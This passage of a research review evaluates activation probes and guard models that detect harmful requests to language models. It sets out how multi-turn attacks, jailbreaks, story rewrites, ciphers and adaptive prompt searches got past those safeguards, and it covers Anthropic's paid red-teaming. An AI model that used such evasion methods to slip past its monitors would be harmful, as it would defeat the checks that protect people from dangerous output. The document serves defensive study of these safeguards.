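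The source of the activations mattered more. Most probes read the residual stream, but these researchers also tried the separate outputs of the attention and feed-forward components. On chemistry, probes on the feed-forward outputs scored 6.6 to 12 percentage points higher than probes on the residual stream, across three base models. On biology, the best source varied by model, so a developer has to test the options for each one.

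The new design still raises false alarms in long professional conversations full of technical terms. Such a conversation can score high in many places, so requiring several high-scoring windows prevents fewer false alarms.

### Multi-turn attacks, known jailbreaks and stories

Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on several kinds of prompt that were rare or absent in training. The table compares their selected probe, the rolling attention design, with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a guard model. It omits the long prompts, which the section on token scores covered.

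| Test | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Harmless multi-turn security conversations flagged | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.46% | 20.65% |

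The multi-turn attacks begin with harmless or ambiguous questions and become openly malicious over several turns. The probe missed about twice as many of them as Flash, possibly in part because only 41 of its 3,175 training examples were attacks of this kind. The reported miss rates are consistent with a test set of 259 conversations, of which the probe missed 68 and Flash missed 35. If the test set was that size, the 95% confidence intervals are about 21% to 32% for the probe and 10% to 18% for Flash, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

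Flash caught more attacks but also flagged more of the harmless security conversations. The two false-positive rates are consistent with 12 and 7 flags out of 61 conversations, which is too small a sample to be confident about the difference. A low miss rate can be misleading on its own. The linear probe with a moving average missed 5.41% of the multi-turn attacks, but it flagged 75.41% of the harmless multi-turn conversations.

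Kramár and colleagues created the known jailbreaks by applying publicly available jailbreaks to the short attacks. Surprisingly, the selected probe missed fewer attacks with the jailbreaks added (2.41%) than without (8.58%), while Flash's miss rate hardly changed. One possible explanation is that the jailbreak text itself raises the probe's score. The test had no harmless requests in the same jailbreak formats, so it can't show whether the probe responds to the harmful request or to the text around it.

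The hardest test for both detectors used attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Another model checked that the response to each story was harmful. The researchers call this test "adaptive red teaming", but in the final version Gemini rewrites each attack only once, without feedback on whether it worked. These attacks succeeded against the probe 42% of the time, and an attacker who could keep trying would probably do better.

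One version of the rolling probe, which uses single-token maxima at run time, had a weighted error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It beat only Flash Lite, at 3.71%, yet the researchers write that it "outperforms all LLMs". The selected probe's error was 2.64%. Elsewhere they describe their best probes as comparable to Flash and Pro, which fits the results better. They estimate that running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running the language models.

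### When an attacker adapts to the probe

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence or gets feedback from it. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each of their safeguards with an automated search for fluent prompts. For each of the 100 harmful requests, the search tried hundreds of candidates and favoured those that passed the safeguard and made the model more likely to comply. They ran the search three times for each request, for a total of 300 attempts per safeguard.

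The middle-layer probe, which had blocked 89% of the undisguised requests, blocked none of the 300 attacked prompts. The attacked prompts scored on average 66.4 points lower than the undisguised requests. Their highest score was −10.5, well below the threshold of −5.2, so a small change to the threshold would not have helped. The model gave a harmful answer in 73% of the attempts with the probe in place and in 74% with no safeguard.

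The zero result is partly a product of the method, because the search selects for prompts that pass the probe. Another experiment shows that the search needed little adaptation to get past it. Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 prompts from eight searches, one without a safeguard and one against each of seven safeguards, and tested each prompt against every safeguard. The middle-layer probe blocked only 30 of the 800. Of the 100 prompts from the search without a safeguard, 76 produced harmful answers from the unprotected model, and 75 did so with the probe in place.

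An attacker who knew nothing about this probe would therefore have evaded it almost as easily, so keeping its weights secret would have made little difference. The failure resembles the one on Google DeepMind's stories, where presenting the request in a new way was enough to make the probe miss it.

The result was different on Llama-2-7B, which refuses harmful requests more readily. The probe blocked 48 of 100 attacked prompts, but the search without a safeguard had succeeded on only one of those 48 requests. The probe was mostly blocking prompts that the model would have refused anyway. Across all 800 prompts, it blocked 64% and changed very few outcomes. Evaluations of a guardrail should therefore count how many harmful answers it prevents, as well as how many attacks it flags.

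One of the other safeguards, a guard model with 8 billion parameters that reads the text, did much better against the search on Vicuna, blocking 96% of the prompts and reducing attack success to 3%. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried a different attack, in which a language model reads the target's replies and rewrites its own prompts. It got past the guard model in 19% of attempts, although it tested only about a thirtieth as many candidates as the search.

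| Safeguard on Vicuna-7B | Success of the automated search | Success of the rewriting attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

The rewriting attack has a success rate of 19% against the guard model (95% confidence interval 15% to 24%), close to the 22% with no safeguard. Searches against a safeguard could build on prompts found without one, so the comparison may understate the guard model's benefit. Still, a developer who had tested the guard model only against the automated search would have expected far more protection.

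The automated grader that labelled answers as harmful or harmless made mistakes. In a sample weighted towards difficult cases, it labelled 402 of 618 answers harmful, while a human annotator who couldn't see its labels judged 494 harmful. Errors of this size can't explain the difference between 3% and 74%, but they make differences of a few percentage points unreliable.

### Combining weak safeguards

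Developers often add safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If an attack gets past one safeguard with probability $p_1$ and another with probability $p_2$, the same prompt gets past both with probability

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)} ,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two outcomes. When $\rho$ is 0, the two safeguards fail independently and the second term disappears.

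Alotaibi and Ahmed's two probes let through 73% and 75% of the automated attacks on Vicuna. If the probes failed independently, 55% of attacks would get past both. But the researchers attacked each probe separately and found that the two attacks tended to succeed on the same requests, with a correlation of 0.646. Adjusting for that correlation raises the estimate to 67%, which matches the share of requests on which both separate attacks succeeded.

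That figure still overstates the protection, because the attacker used a different prompt against each probe. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the two probes together, they succeeded in 75% of attempts, compared with 73% against the middle-layer probe alone, so adding the second probe gave no measurable benefit.

The 0.646 correlation between the two probes could arise without a shared blind spot, because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. Independent runs of the same search against the unprotected model had an average pairwise correlation of 0.620, and the probes' correlation falls within their range of 0.564 to 0.658. Among safeguards other than the guard model, accounting for each request's difficulty removed 71% of the average correlation.

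A larger combination helped somewhat. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time against all six safeguards other than the guard model together, compared with 65% against the best of the six alone. A developer relying on the separate results would have expected 47%, an improvement more than twice as large as the actual one.

Combining safeguards also made the system refuse far more harmless prompts. With all seven in place, attack success fell to 2%, but the system refused 83% of the benchmark's harmless prompts and 99.5% of those from OR-Bench, compared with 8% and 16% for the unprotected model. Any one safeguard could block a prompt, so the combined system's refusal rates don't apply to a cascade that averages scores or uses a guard model to confirm flags.

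### Human red-teaming of Anthropic's cascade

Anthropic paid people to attack four generations of its classifiers, the last of which is the cascade that includes a probe. Cunningham and colleagues asked the testers to find a single strategy for getting detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an unprotected model's answer. The researchers call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeds on more than five questions.

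The last column of the table is a 95% confidence interval calculated from the published counts.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.0100–0.0320 |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0088 | 0.0011–0.0320 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.0029–0.0205 |
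| Cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.0281 |

The cascade with a probe had the lowest rate, but one event gives very little information about the true rate. The intervals assume that testers find vulnerabilities at a constant average rate. The number they find then follows a Poisson distribution. If $m$ is the expected number, the probability of finding exactly $k$ is

$$P(k)=\frac{e^{-m}m^k}{k!}.$$

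For one observed vulnerability, the lower limit is 0.025, the value of $m$ at which the chance of finding one or more is 2.5%. The upper limit is 5.57, the value at which the chance of finding one or none is 2.5%. Dividing both by 198 thousand queries gives about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand. This range overlaps most of the interval for the oldest system.

Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real improvement, so a direct comparison is more informative. Testers found 14 high-risk vulnerabilities in the oldest and newest systems combined, and the newest received 22% of the two systems' queries. If both systems were equally vulnerable, there would be about a 15% chance of finding at most one of the 14 in the newest. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the newest system is less vulnerable.

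The intervals understate the uncertainty. A tester may send thousands of variations on one idea, so the queries aren't independent. The four systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the payments and the questions between tests. A falling rate could partly reflect these differences.

Other results are encouraging. The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the cascade that includes a probe, and found no attack that made the protected model answer all eight questions in half the detail an unprotected model would give. They needed 30 hours to find its one high-risk vulnerability, while each earlier system had at least one that took less time to find. This comparison of times is biased towards the newest system, though, because the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually take less time than a single discovery.

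The failure to find a universal jailbreak also does not prove that none exists. Paid testers found none that fully defeated the earlier cascade of two text classifiers either. Experts outside the bounty programme later found some, but needed substantial effort and automated tools.

The red-teaming covered one group of weapons-related subjects and tested the complete system, including Claude's own refusals and the text classifier. Anthropic doesn't report a comparable test without the probe, so it is unclear how much the probe contributed. Anthropic also tested the probe separately, but only on existing attacks.

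### Whether activations are harder to manipulate than text

Activations should plausibly be harder to manipulate than text. An attacker chooses the words of a prompt directly but can change the activations only through the model, which still has to interpret a disguised request correctly to answer it usefully.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* tested probes on prompts written in five ciphers. Before Llama-3.1-8B could read the ciphers, the probes had an AUROC of about 0.60. After fine-tuning taught the model to read them, the same probes reached an AUROC of up to 0.989, close to the 0.999 on plain text. The probes had never learned the ciphers, so the improvement came from the model's ability to decode them.

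Heavy disguises can also make the answer less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions, using two jailbreaks that hide both the request and the reply. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. If a better detector forces attackers to use heavier disguises, they may get worse answers even when they succeed. A better text classifier could have the same effect, and the gap between the two jailbreaks suggests that attackers can look for disguises that reduce accuracy less.

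The argument has a gap, however, because the model may represent the harmful request somewhere in its activations without the probe detecting it. An attacker only has to lower the probe's score, not remove all the information about the request. This may explain how Vicuna understood the attacked prompts well enough to answer them while the middle-layer probe rated them as harmless.

The evidence from adaptive attacks is mixed. RTV, the detector that compares 15 similarities, let through only 7% of its designers' own attacks, but they tested it on a single model. Alotaibi and Ahmed's middle-layer probe failed completely on Vicuna. Kramár and colleagues, whose work informed the probes in Gemini, say their techniques "do not significantly reduce" the success rate of adaptive attacks. The cipher experiments didn't include an attacker who knew about the probe.

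Comparisons with text-based detectors are also inconclusive. Flash caught more of the stories than Google DeepMind's probe did, but fewer of the known jailbreaks. Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model outperformed their probes easily against one attack but only slightly against the other. The guard model had 8 billion parameters, so its advantage may come from its size and training rather than from reading text.

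Combining activations with text has better support. Anthropic's probe and text classifier together caught more of a fixed set of jailbreaks than either did alone. But an adaptive attacker can search for a prompt that fools both. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, attacks succeeded in 3.0% of attempts against the guard model alone and 2.3% against the guard model with two probes and four other safeguards. Each test had 300 attempts, so the results differed by two successful attacks.
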